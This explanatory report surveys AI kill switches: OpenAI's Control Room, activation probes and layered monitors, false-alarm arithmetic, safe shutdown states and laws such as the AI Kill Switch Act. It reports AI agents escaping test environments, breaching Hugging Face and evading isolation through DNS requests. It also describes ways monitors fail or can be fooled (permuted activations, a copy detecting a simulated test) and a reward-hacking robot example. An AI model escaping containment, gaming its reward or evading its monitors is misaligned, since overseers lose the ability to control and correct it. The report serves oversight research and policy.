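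OpenAI has built a system called Control Room, based on continuing approval, for its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that every research job has an identification number, and the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission to continue. The delay arises because the software stores recent answers and reuses them instead of checking every time. If Control Room fails, no job gets any output. The check works the same way for different models, but somebody or something still has to decide when to withdraw permission.

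A limit on computing can be equally simple. A language model produces text piece by piece and may never produce the piece that marks the end, so the software running it stops after a fixed number of pieces. Melo and colleagues point out that this limit does not stop an agent program that keeps calling the model, and they propose a counter for the whole system. If agents are spread over several cloud services, the providers would have to combine their counts.

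A trigger based on actions can distinguish a long but harmless job from a dangerous one. In July 2026 OpenAI paused access to a model built for long tasks after seeing it fail in ways that earlier tests had missed. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, the company then began monitoring whole sequences of actions. For example, reading a customer file and sending an email may each be innocent, but together they could be a data leak. A lawmaker might instead define the trigger by the damage an incident has caused. This requires less knowledge of the system, but the shutdown would come only after the damage had occurred.

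Capability tests can trigger precautions before a model does anything wrong. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the Critical level in hacking. The company extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools and kept many research jobs paused until they met stricter security requirements.

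Such a threshold works only if the tests cover the right abilities. Conitzer's self-triggered shutdown has the same weakness.

### Reading a model's internal activity

A detector might also look for signs of trouble inside the model. As a neural network processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations. An activation probe is a small program that looks for patterns in these numbers. In its simplest form, it multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

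score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Here the h's are the activations, the w's are the probe's weights and b is a constant. Developers collect activations from examples of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, then adjust the weights until the unacceptable examples get higher scores. The probe raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

A probe's weights have to fit the particular model. A probe with 4,000 weights can't read a layer that produces 8,000 activations. Even two models with the same architecture can represent the same information in different places, because training usually starts from random numbers.

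Suppose a layer has two activations, and a probe with weights 1 and −1 raises an alarm when the score is above 2. If the activations are 3 and 0, the score is 3 and the alarm goes off. An engineer could swap the two units, along with their connections, without changing the network's outputs. The activations would then be 0 and 3, the score would be −3, and the probe would miss the same behaviour.

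An engineer could transfer a probe from one model to another by running the same texts through both and fitting a translation between their activations. That would require access to both models' internals, and if the second model wasn't a neural network, it might have no activations to translate. Anyone with the weights of an open-weight model can build a probe for it, but when the model runs on a private computer, only the computer's owner can make sure that the probe is running and its alarms have any effect.

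OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system with several layers, the first of which uses activation probes. The company is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends a random 5 per cent of the activity the probes don't flag to the next layer. In that layer, another AI model reviews the agent's recent conversation, written reasoning and tool use. A reviewer that reads text needs less fitting to each model than a probe does, but it depends on the agent's text revealing what the agent is doing.

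### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose that 1 run in 10,000 is dangerous. A detector catches 99 per cent of the dangerous runs but also raises an alarm on 1 per cent of the harmless ones. A million runs would give these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous runs | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless runs | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about 1 in 100, are real. The detector is accurate, but harmless runs are so common that even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than real ones.

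If every alarm stopped a run automatically, the detector would halt about 10,000 harmless runs to catch 99 dangerous ones. If a person instead spent half an hour investigating each alarm, this would take 5,049 hours, or 51 hours for every dangerous run found. Investigators might also stop taking alarms seriously after dozens of false ones in a row.

A second check can help a great deal. Suppose another detector, equally accurate, examines only the runs the first one flagged. It would also flag 98 dangerous runs and 100 harmless ones, so about half of the remaining alarms would be real. This calculation assumes the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. If the same unusual but harmless behaviour triggered both, the second would add little.

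OpenAI takes this approach in its layered system. It tunes the probes to catch as much as possible, accepting false alarms, and slower, more expensive reviewers then check what the probes flag. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

A detection rate of 99 per cent may be optimistic. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. The monitor missed 20 of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. Anthropic had designed these attacks specially, so ordinary misbehaviour might be easier to detect. But if the detector in the example caught only half of the dangerous runs, it would miss 50, and about 1 alarm in 200 would be real.

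It is also hard to measure how well a detector catches the most serious cases, because they are rare. SecurityBrief New Zealand describes a period in which OpenAI's monitoring raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many from deliberate tests, but none at the highest level. Either nothing that serious happened or the monitor missed it, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company has not said how many false alerts have led to a stop.

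### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

Under a procedure OpenAI described in August 2026, its monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The teams have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The new rule therefore requires a pause when there is doubt, whereas in June the staff on call let a test continue after an alert. The rule covers only the highest-priority alerts; applying it to every alarm in the earlier example would be very disruptive. A pause is also easier to reverse than a permanent shutdown, so it is more reasonable to pause on weak evidence.

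Raising the alarm takes additional time on top of the 30 minutes. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something worrying. If both steps took the full time, the activity could continue for an hour. Control Room's 35 seconds would add only about 1 per cent to that wait, so a faster switch would barely shorten it.

A delay of an hour would probably have been short enough in the Hugging Face incident in July. OpenAI replayed the incident with its new monitors, which raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI did this reconstruction itself and has published no independent check of it. During the real incident, the monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running on those tests.

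A case in September is better evidence, because the monitors were running during live training. A model used requests to the internet's address system to get out of a supposedly isolated environment. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its most advanced models while it strengthened the isolation.

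OpenAI told two members of the US Congress in September that its engineers were building automated shutdown and that it eventually aimed to make procedures for severe problems fully autonomous (The Next Web, 2026). By November, Raj reports, a monitoring system could send a stop order directly to Control Room. This could save the half-hour of human review, but a false alarm could then stop a job before anyone had looked at it.

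### Testing a copy before anything goes wrong

Even a fast response to observed behaviour starts after the behaviour has begun. Arnold and Scheutz, in *The “big red button” is too late*, criticise research on stop buttons for concentrating on whether an AI will let people press the button. That research largely leaves open what behaviour should prompt someone to press it, how anyone would notice that behaviour, and how much damage the AI could do in the meantime. Arnold and Scheutz would keep the button as a backup but have the system test itself continually.

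Their proposal is an "ethical core", a layer of software between the hardware and the AI. The AI runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the core can copy, start and stop. The core works as follows:

1. At unpredictable times, it sets up a simulation that matches what the AI's sensors are detecting.
2. It copies the AI and connects the copy to the simulation, while the original continues its normal work.
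3. It presents the copy with an ethical problem that has a known right answer.
4. If the copy responds acceptably, the core shuts down the copy and lets the original continue.
5. If the copy fails, the core shuts down both.

Arnold and Scheutz give the example of a rescue robot that earns credit for reporting the locations of wounded people. It might learn that it can earn more by wounding healthy people and then reporting them. If a copy did this in the simulation, the core could stop the real robot before it hurt anyone. Because the real robot takes no part in the simulation, it wouldn't learn which behaviour led to the shutdown.

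Arnold and Scheutz deliberately designed the core to work without knowledge of the AI's architecture. It needs access only to the AI's inputs and outputs and to the computer the AI runs on. They would prefer AI systems built with explicit ethical rules that engineers could verify, but they expect that most developers won't build them.

However, the core needs a lot of information about the AI's surroundings. A simulation for a web server can be fairly simple, but one for a search-and-rescue robot has to include people, rubble and the likely effects of every movement. An agent with access to the open web would need a convincing imitation of any site it might visit. The core also needs a list of ethical principles and enough different scenarios to test them all.

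The test also works only if the copy can't tell it is in a simulation. Arnold and Scheutz compare the danger to Volkswagen's emissions scandal, in which cars detected official tests and polluted less during them. They argue that even a very intelligent AI would find it hard to fake the right answers, because inventing an ethical problem with a known solution takes less computation than solving one. But an AI that can solve the problem may still behave differently outside the simulation. Arnold and Scheutz accept that passing the test doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

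Groups of agents are also difficult to handle, because an agent might do nothing harmful itself but help another agent cause harm, or contribute to harm that appears only much later. Arnold and Scheutz don't yet have a way to decide how responsible each agent is in such cases, so the core couldn't determine which of them to stop.

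## Reaching a safe state after the stop

Stopping a machine does not always make it safe. On the evening of July 5, 2013, an engineer parked a freight train loaded with crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, about seven miles from the town of Lac-Mégantic. He applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also relied on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain pressure. When the locomotive caught fire that night, firefighters shut off its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, as the railway's instructions directed. According to Perez, the air pressure then leaked away, the train rolled into the town and derailed, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

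An AI can provide the same kind of support as that locomotive. If its output keeps something upright, in balance or on course, ending the computation removes that support. The safe state, in which the stopped system does no further harm, therefore depends mostly on what the AI controls and much less on how it works inside.

### Three ways to stop a robot arm

The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 divides stops into three categories, according to what happens to the machine's power. For a robot arm carrying a tray of glasses, they work like this:

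| Category | Power to the motors | What the arm does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes off immediately | The brakes stop each joint as fast as they can, and the arm may swerve off its programmed path |
| 1 | Goes off once the arm has stopped | The motors slow the arm along its path, then the brakes hold it |
| 2 | Stays on | The motors slow the arm along its path, then hold it still |

A Category 0 stop relies least on the control system, but cutting the power alone doesn't stop an arm. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Subfunction* explains that the joints keep turning through inertia, so the brakes must act at the same time. If the tray is moving at one metre a second and slows evenly over half a second, it travels another 25 centimetres. The jolt may also throw off the glasses.

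A category 1 stop is gentler, but it needs a working controller. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, the company's arms use category 0 when there is a fault in the safety-related parts of the control system, and the need for a working controller is probably the reason. *Protective stop and emergency stop*, from the manual for an ABB robot controller, describes a category 1 stop in which the motors brake the arm and the power goes off after about a second. A time limit like this also restricts how long a faulty controller could keep the arm moving.

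After a category 2 stop, the arm can resume at once, but a fault could still make it move. *Stop Category*, from wenglor, therefore rules out category 2 stops in case of danger and allows them only for changes of operating mode.

If a separate controller does the braking, an engineer can choose between these categories without knowing whether a neural network or a hand-written program plans the arm's movements. The choice depends more on what the arm is carrying. An electromagnet holding a steel plate will drop it if the power fails, so the magnet has to stay on after the motors go off. And if the arm has pinned somebody against a wall, it shouldn't lock in place, because rescuers need to move it.

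### From escalators to AI agents

Perez compares stops on escalators, in process plants, on railways and in AI agents. An escalator needs almost no shutdown sequence because pressing the button is generally safe. Even so, Washington's transit authority had a "glide stop" for ordinary halts, which brought the steps gently to rest within 60 inches. An emergency stop is immediate and can injure riders.

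A process plant, such as a refinery, has to shut down in sequence because it contains heat, pressure and half-reacted material. Engineers plan the shutdown in advance and add several layers of protection. Operators respond to alarms, and if a measurement crosses a threshold, an automatic system brings the plant to a defined safe state. Relief valves and physical containment limit the harm if both fail. In a common design, a loss of power also moves the plant towards its safe state, but only because the engineers knew the process well enough to choose whether each valve should open or close.

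On a railway, the stop sequence also has to protect other trains, because a stationary train is an obstacle to the next one. In 1898 the Metropolitan Railway's rules required the guard of a stalled train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and lay detonators on the track, small charges that went off under the wheels of an approaching train to warn its driver. Where a train stops matters too. If a passenger pulls the alarm at a platform, the brakes come on. Between stations, a modern train keeps going, and the driver decides whether to stop or continue to the next platform, where people can get off safely.

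Stopping AI agents can involve all of these difficulties at once. Perez lists six places where an operator could act: the model, its connections to tools, the server running the agent program, the servers running the model, the processors and the power supply. Stopping the agent at each place leaves different work unfinished. If the model stops answering, for example, the program may still be carrying out the last requests. If the operator blocks one tool, the program may try another. The EU's AI Act requires that high-risk systems can halt "in a safe state", but Perez points out that whether an agent has done so depends on which part the operator stopped and what they preserved at each step.

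### Vehicles that cannot simply cut out

Engineers design an automated vehicle to reach a minimal-risk condition, a stable, stopped state, when the vehicle can't safely continue. On a motorway, this might mean pulling onto the hard shoulder, or stopping in the lane with the hazard lights on if there is no shoulder. A car that slows evenly from 110 kilometres an hour over ten seconds travels about 150 metres, and something has to steer it the whole way.

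In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the automated system will do all the steering, accelerating, braking and signalling. The manufacturer must show that the design is robust through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. An official of the working party behind the rules expects them to take effect in January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

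GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists a change from May 2026 that replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The new phrase refers to the state the vehicle should reach rather than a particular movement. This requirement can apply to any driving AI, but each manufacturer still has to work out how its own vehicle will reach that state. If the fault is in the driving AI itself, the vehicle needs a second system, perhaps a much simpler one, that can still detect its surroundings and steer well enough to stop.

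The fallback can itself be dangerous. In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The taxi stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her underneath. The safe state was to remain stopped, but the system had not recognised that she was under the car. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation.

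### An agent halted halfway through a payment

Software can also stop at a bad moment. Suppose a bank's AI agent is moving £500 from a customer's savings account to her current account, which is on a separate computer system. The agent withdraws the £500 from savings, waits for confirmation, then deposits it in the current account. An operator halts the agent after the withdrawal is confirmed but before the deposit. The kill switch has worked, but the money is in neither account, and the customer's rent payment may fail that evening.

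If both accounts were in one database, the bank could treat the debit and the credit as a single transaction. The database would then make both changes or neither, no matter when the agent stopped. An agent that works across several companies' systems usually can't rely on this, so somebody has to find out what it had done and finish or undo the work.

That requires a log. The agent program has to make an entry before each request as well as after each confirmation, because a halt could come between the two:

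| Last entry in the log | Where the £500 may be | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| About to request the debit | In savings, or in neither account | Ask the savings system whether it made the debit |
| Debit confirmed | In neither account | Make the credit or return the money |
| About to request the credit | In neither account, or in the current account | Ask the current-account system whether it made the credit |
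| Credit confirmed | In the current account | Nothing |

Each request should also have a unique reference number, so the bank's systems can detect and ignore repeats. Otherwise, an agent that restarts and repeats the debit request might take out another £500. The log should be stored where the agent can't alter it, preferably on another machine, since a sudden power cut can corrupt records.

Reversing an action may not solve the whole problem. Returning the £500 to savings corrects the balance but doesn't pay the rent. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be reversed at all. Perez suggests that the law should require a delay before some actions become irreversible. A bank might hold a transfer before settling it, or a company might keep deleted files recoverable for a while. He would limit these delays to actions whose potential harm justifies them, and make exceptions where waiting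 would be dangerous.

If a person has to take over, they need a list of unfinished actions, the authority to settle them, and their own access to both systems, because the stop may have revoked the agent's credentials. The bank also needs enough staff to settle every unfinished action. If the agent makes 2,000 transfers an hour and each is half-finished for two seconds, a halt will leave about one unfinished on average. If the second system takes an hour to respond, the halt will leave about 2,000 unfinished.

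The designer therefore has to know which steps belong together, which can be undone and by when, and who may decide what to do with the rest. None of this depends on the type of neural network. The AI does matter in one respect, because an agent that plans for itself, unlike a program that always follows the same steps, may combine actions in ways the designer never listed.

The bank can reduce this problem by giving the agent a single "transfer" tool. Ordinary software would then carry out both halves, and could finish a transfer after the agent had stopped. An operator could refuse new work, let that software complete the transfers in progress, and then revoke its access. This is equivalent to a category 1 stop, in which the power goes off only after the arm has come to rest. Waiting for transfers to finish won't help if they are the danger, for instance if the agent is stealing the money.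 The operator must then block them at once and deal with the half-finished ones afterwards.

### The same model as a chatbot

A chatbot that only answers questions can stop safely at any moment. If the operator cuts it off mid-word, the user sees an incomplete sentence, but nothing is damaged or lost.

The bank's agent could run on the same model, with the same weights and hardware. All the extra work of stopping it safely comes from its access to the accounts.

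Even a chatbot can cause harm by going silent, because a user might be following its instructions for treating an injury or confiding in it during a personal crisis. For a user in crisis, the safe state includes another person taking over. Perez describes a Californian bill, never enacted, that would have kept a companion chatbot silent after repeated signs of a crisis until a human moderator had reviewed the conversation. It would also have barred the operator from describing the pause as a punishment.

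Other people may depend on a system without ever talking to it. Perez imagines an AI agent that shuts down the desalination plants supplying most of a country's drinking water by diverting electricity to its own computing. Halting the agent doesn't restart the plants, which need days to recover. He proposes requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service during an AI-related interruption, enough to triage patients, authorise payments or keep water flowing.

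### Letting each system declare its own safe state

A general kill switch could leave these details to the people who know each system. Every system would accept the same stop command, and its developer would declare in a standard format what its safe state is, which steps lead to it and how long they take. The declarations might look like this:

| System | Safe state | Stopping sequence |
|---|---|---|
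| Chatbot served from a data centre | No output | Stop answering |
| Learning robot | At rest, holding its load, with nobody trapped | Slow down along a clear path, apply the brakes, cut power to the motors |
| Agents on several cloud services | No half-finished actions and no queued tasks | Refuse new work, freeze the queues, settle unfinished actions, revoke credentials |
| Open-weight model on a private computer | Depends on what the owner has connected to it | Only the owner can provide one |

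The interface would also have to report back to the operator. In 2013, passengers pulled the alarm when smoke filled a London Underground carriage at Holland Park station. The alarm worked, but they noticed little or no response, and about 13 of them climbed out onto the track. An operator who sees no response from an AI might also take drastic action, such as cutting the power halfway through a safe shutdown. The system should therefore confirm that it has received the command, report its progress, and signal when it has reached the safe state. If no confirmation arrives, the operator should assume that the system is still running. Similarly, under the railway rules of 1898, a driver had to treat the absence of any further signal after a detonator went off as a danger signal.

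But a declaration in a standard format can still be false. The developer may have forgotten a step, or the owner may have given the agent a new tool since then. A company that dislikes interruptions might also claim that its system needs six hours to stop safely. The operator would need a second command that stops the system immediately, and a time limit after which to use it. Somebody independent has to judge whether that limit is reasonable, which takes knowledge of the task.

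The AI shouldn't control the stopping sequence, since it may be what has gone wrong. The separate software that does control the sequence needs protection too. In 2017, according to Perez, investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant that could reprogram the controllers responsible for bringing the plant to a safe state. They discovered the malware only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

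Testing can catch many wrong declarations. A tester could interrupt a ten-step task at 11 points (before, between and after the steps) and check the result each time. Five agents working through ten steps each would have 11⁵, or 161,051, combinations of stopping points. The sequences may also conflict. If two agents each wait for the other to finish before stopping, neither will reach its safe state, even though both declarations were correct when the agents ran alone.

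### Before restarting

A robot arm that has lost power needs a deliberate restart, which Rainbow Robotics' *Stop Category* says should happen only after somebody has removed the danger. An AI system needs the same check, and some others as well:

- **Evidence.** Investigators should copy the logs, the agent's memory and the weights that were in use before a restart can overwrite them.
- **Unfinished work.** Somebody should settle half-finished actions and inspect the queues, or old tasks may start running as soon as the agent comes back.
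- **Changes since the stop.** Account balances may be different, and somebody may be standing where the robot is about to move. The system should check its surroundings again instead of continuing from its last record.
- **The stop itself.** The operator should test it again, especially if the repair changed the model or its tools.

Aviation has a well-developed version of this process. When the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes, it allowed aircraft already in the air to continue to their next planned landing. As Perez explains, every aircraft needed specified corrections before it could fly again, and the fleet's return also involved new software, pilot training and a review by the regulator. The agency set no date for the return and did not make it depend on completing the accident investigation. The order lasted 20 months. By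 contrast, when Anthropic restored Fable 5, no established procedure determined what the company had to prove first.

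## Laws and standards that require a stop for many kinds of AI

The order that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 was an export control. Perez searched US federal and state AI law and found nothing that gives a public authority the power to halt a running system.

Lawmakers who want to require a stop for many kinds of AI have to describe it for systems they have never seen. They can specify the result the stop must achieve (a requirement), the signals a system must accept (an interface) or the working parts of the stop (a mechanism). A mechanism is the easiest to inspect but the most likely to be unsuitable for the next kind of AI.

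### The stop button in the EU's AI Act

Under Article 14(4)(e) of the European Union's AI Act, the people who oversee a system the Act classes as high-risk, such as one that sorts job applicants, must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The system must then halt in a safe state.

That wording requires a way to stop the system but doesn't specify the mechanism. It mentions a button, but "or a similar procedure" makes the button optional. The requirement could apply equally to a neural network, a set of hand-written rules or something not yet invented.

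The provider, the company that supplies the system, must build in the stop, assess it in the technical documentation and explain it in the instructions. The organisation that uses the system must suspend it if there is reason to think it poses a risk even when used as instructed. Regulators can order a company to withdraw or recall a dangerous system, but Perez points out that they have no power to operate the stop themselves.

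The duty can also fall on a company that has little control over the system. A firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, becomes the provider. As Perez explains, the original company may still be running the model, but it owes the new provider only cooperation, information and reasonable technical access. For example, a recruitment firm that builds a screening tool on a language model in another company's data centre can stop its own program from sending requests. That is probably enough for a screening tool, but it would not be enough for an agent that had already started jobs on other companies' servers.

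Article 14 was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) came into force a week earlier and postponed it. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new date as December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment. The trade association Leaseurope gives August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI built into products.

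One reason for the delay was that technical standards were late. The EU had written one requirement for every high-risk system and left others to work out the engineering. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, says in its opening recitals that the standards were supposed to give companies technical solutions for complying, and that their absence had made compliance harder than expected.

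The European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model, such as the one behind the screening tool, to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power concerns a model's availability on the market, so it would do little about published weights that people have already downloaded.

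### Shutdown rules in California, South Korea and Britain

California's legislature passed a more explicit rule in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant they would stop training the model and stop running it and every derivative the developer controlled. Developers would also have had to state in advance when they would use the shutdown, and to consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure. The governor vetoed the bill on September 29.

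SB 1047 also set a requirement without specifying how to meet it, but it listed what had to stop, which would have made compliance easier to check. The requirement covered only models under the developer's control, which kept it feasible for open-weight models. But a developer could have carried out a "full" shutdown while thousands of copies kept running on other people's computers.

South Korea has had an emergency shutdown rule since 2020. Under its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency may ask a company to activate an emergency shutdown if necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The company must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown mechanism. A company that never built one would be unable to carry out the request, and might argue that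 this was good cause.

A newer Korean law, the Framework Act on AI, took effect in January 2026. According to Perez, it mentions emergency shutdown once, in a provision that funds research into how to implement such a shutdown. Korea had created the power to order a shutdown more than five years earlier.

British MPs have tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would allow ministers to acquire last-resort powers during an AI emergency. The Secretary of State could then direct the shutdown of a data centre, or of AI systems that the data centre uses or deploys. When A-Team Insight reported on the amendment in the first half of 2026, the government had not endorsed it and the House of Commons had not yet considered it.

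Of all these texts, the British one comes closest to specifying a shutdown mechanism, because it identifies equipment to switch off. It would also fill a gap, since Perez found no AI law in force that covers servers, chips or the power supply. However, the same data centre may also run trading and settlement systems. A-Team Insight warns that shutting these down could create new risks for financial markets, and that a more targeted shutdown requires tested procedures and a record of which services depend on which machines.

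### The AI Kill Switch Act

In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. The bill's number is H.R. 9917. Lieu's office published a text dated July 13, under which the Department of Homeland Security would have to issue a rule requiring certain companies to maintain the ability to:

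- stop inference, which means running the model to produce outputs;
- end users' access to the system;
- suspend any account, user or pattern of use that the company or the department identifies as a risk;
- shut the system down.

The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), also lists throttling, or slowing a system down, among the abilities companies would need. Under the July 13 text, the department must consider requiring throttling, disabling a single capability, and moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the AI, but it does not have to require any of them.

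The bill covers AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It applies only if a company operates the system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt.

A popular language model served from a data centre fits this description well. A company that hosts an open-weight model could be covered too, but it could stop only its own copies, and someone running the weights at home would be exempt. A robot that runs its model on board may not count as a hosted service. For agents spread over several clouds, the department could give orders to a large enough company that sold access to the model but, as Perez notes, not to the firms that only supply the computing.

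The department could order a company to act after a "covered incident" outside structured testing. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with it;
- unintended conduct by the AI that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the AI of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
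- loss of control, in which the AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by altering its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights.

Officials can count deaths and add up damage without knowing anything about the model, but only after the harm has happened. Proving that an AI has concealed an intention would require evidence of that intention, and how to get it depends on the kind of model. Loss of control has no minimum severity, so a literal reading might include a chatbot that keeps steering conversations towards one subject.

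The company would carry out the order itself, because the bill gives the department no direct access to a developer's servers, according to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The company would also have to preserve the weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which federal officials would then check. It could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, though this would not suspend the order, or go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Penalties would be up to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

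Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to the events of June and July 2026, but the July 13 text probably would not have covered either event. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, though lawyers could dispute whether agents that have escaped a test are still part of it. In the Fable 5 case, the government objected to a way around the model's safeguards, which is not one of the four kinds of incident. The model was also three days old, so it had no revenue from the previous year unless officials treated it as part of an older product.

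The department would revise the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, taking into account how developers release model weights. The binding rule on shutdown abilities would be due 90 days after the bill became law, but voluntary standards for shutting a system down would not be due until day 180, so companies might have to meet the requirement before the guidance existed.

Developers would decide how to build the switch. The text sets no deadline for completing a stop beyond "as soon as practicable", and it doesn't require a safe state or a test of the switch before an emergency. Perez adds that the text places no time limit on an order and sets no conditions for resuming operation. Technical defects do not count as violations if the company corrects them within 30 days of discovery, so a company whose switch failed during an emergency might avoid a penalty by repairing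 it within that period.

Supporters say that a reliable stop would help the industry because customers would trust AI with more important work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Reason for *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law to respond to an intrusion immediately. He also expects companies to meet the legal minimum and then stop competing on safety. That worry seems partly justified, since a company that serves its model from data centres can already do most of what the bill requires. Anthropic, for example, cut off every user of Fable 5 without a kill switch law. For such a company, the main change would be that the government could order the stop.

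On November 26, 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Broadband Breakfast reported that Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If the bill doesn't pass by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress in January.

### What technical standards add

Standards bodies often supply the engineering detail that laws leave out. Two standards from 2024 cover stopping for a very wide range of systems.

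The international technical specification ISO/IEC TS 8200 provides a framework for making automated AI systems controllable. It covers observing a system's state, moving it from one state to another, and transferring control between the AI and a person or another system. It also covers the cost of a transfer, the uncertainty that can arise during one, and ways to verify that the controls work.

IEEE 7009, a standard from an engineers' association, covers fail-safe design for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. It includes procedures for measuring, testing and certifying a system's ability to fail safely, on a scale from weak to strong.

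Both standards can be so broad because they standardise the questions an engineer asks, while the answers depend on the system. Someone applying either standard to a warehouse robot and a payments agent would have to identify each system's possible states, decide which were safe, and work out how long a transfer of control could take. Neither standard is binding by itself, although a law or a contract could make it so.

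The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary risk framework calls for organisations to have mechanisms for disengaging or deactivating AI systems. Microsoft's internal standard requires developers to describe how they would turn features off and how long this would take to reach every place where the system runs. The shutdown time is a useful measurement because it makes sense for any architecture. But Perez observes that the standard assumes features can be turned off and doesn't require anybody to build that ability.

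### Seven binding rules among forty

To find out how common such rules are, Perez examined 40 laws, treaties, standards and company policies whose main purpose is to govern AI, leaving out rules for older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes. He checked whether each document gave a public authority the power to order a halt, required a private party to carry one out, or required developers to build in the ability to halt. Only seven contained a binding provision of any of these kinds.

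Only three of the seven laws counted as kill switch laws provide for stopping a system in operation: the EU's AI Act, the older Korean law and Vietnam's Law on AI. Of these, only the EU's requires a built-in ability to stop. Vietnam's requires developers to respond to a serious incident by fixing, suspending or recalling the system, and it lets the authorities order a suspension or recall. Among the other laws, California's AI Transparency Act requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has removed the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated. China's 2023 rules require companies to stop generating illegal content.

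The total of 40 includes 13 American state laws on companion chatbots, none of which requires a halt. Counting them as one entry would make the result seven out of 28. Perez says that his selection is probably not exhaustive, and it omits ISO/IEC TS 8200 and IEEE 7009.

A company may also have a switch without having a rule that requires one. Perez found that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI contain nothing about halting a model that is already running, but OpenAI has built Control Room, which can halt one within 35 seconds.

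### What was missing when nothing stopped the harm

Perez used the AI Incident Database to study what happened in practice. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded the incidents by judging whether AI was central to the harm, what had stopped the system, and what could have stopped it if nothing did. Perez had developed these questions on 80 other incidents. He resolved the models' disagreements by applying rules he had fixed beforehand and by deciding some cases himself. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental.

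The system was stopped in 241 of the remaining 1,213 incidents. Only 32 of those stops came from a technical device that cut in while the system was running, which most people would call a kill switch. In the others, the company withdrew the system, a platform or cloud provider cut it off, or a regulator or court ordered a halt.

In 340 of the other 972 incidents, somebody had a stop available and didn't use it. In the remaining 632, a stop would have been possible but something was missing, either the legal authority to use existing means or the technical means themselves:

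| | Legal authority missing | Technical means missing | Share that lacked authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| **By type of harm** | | | |
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| **By type of system** | | | |
| Not an agent | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agent | 5 | 30 | 14% |

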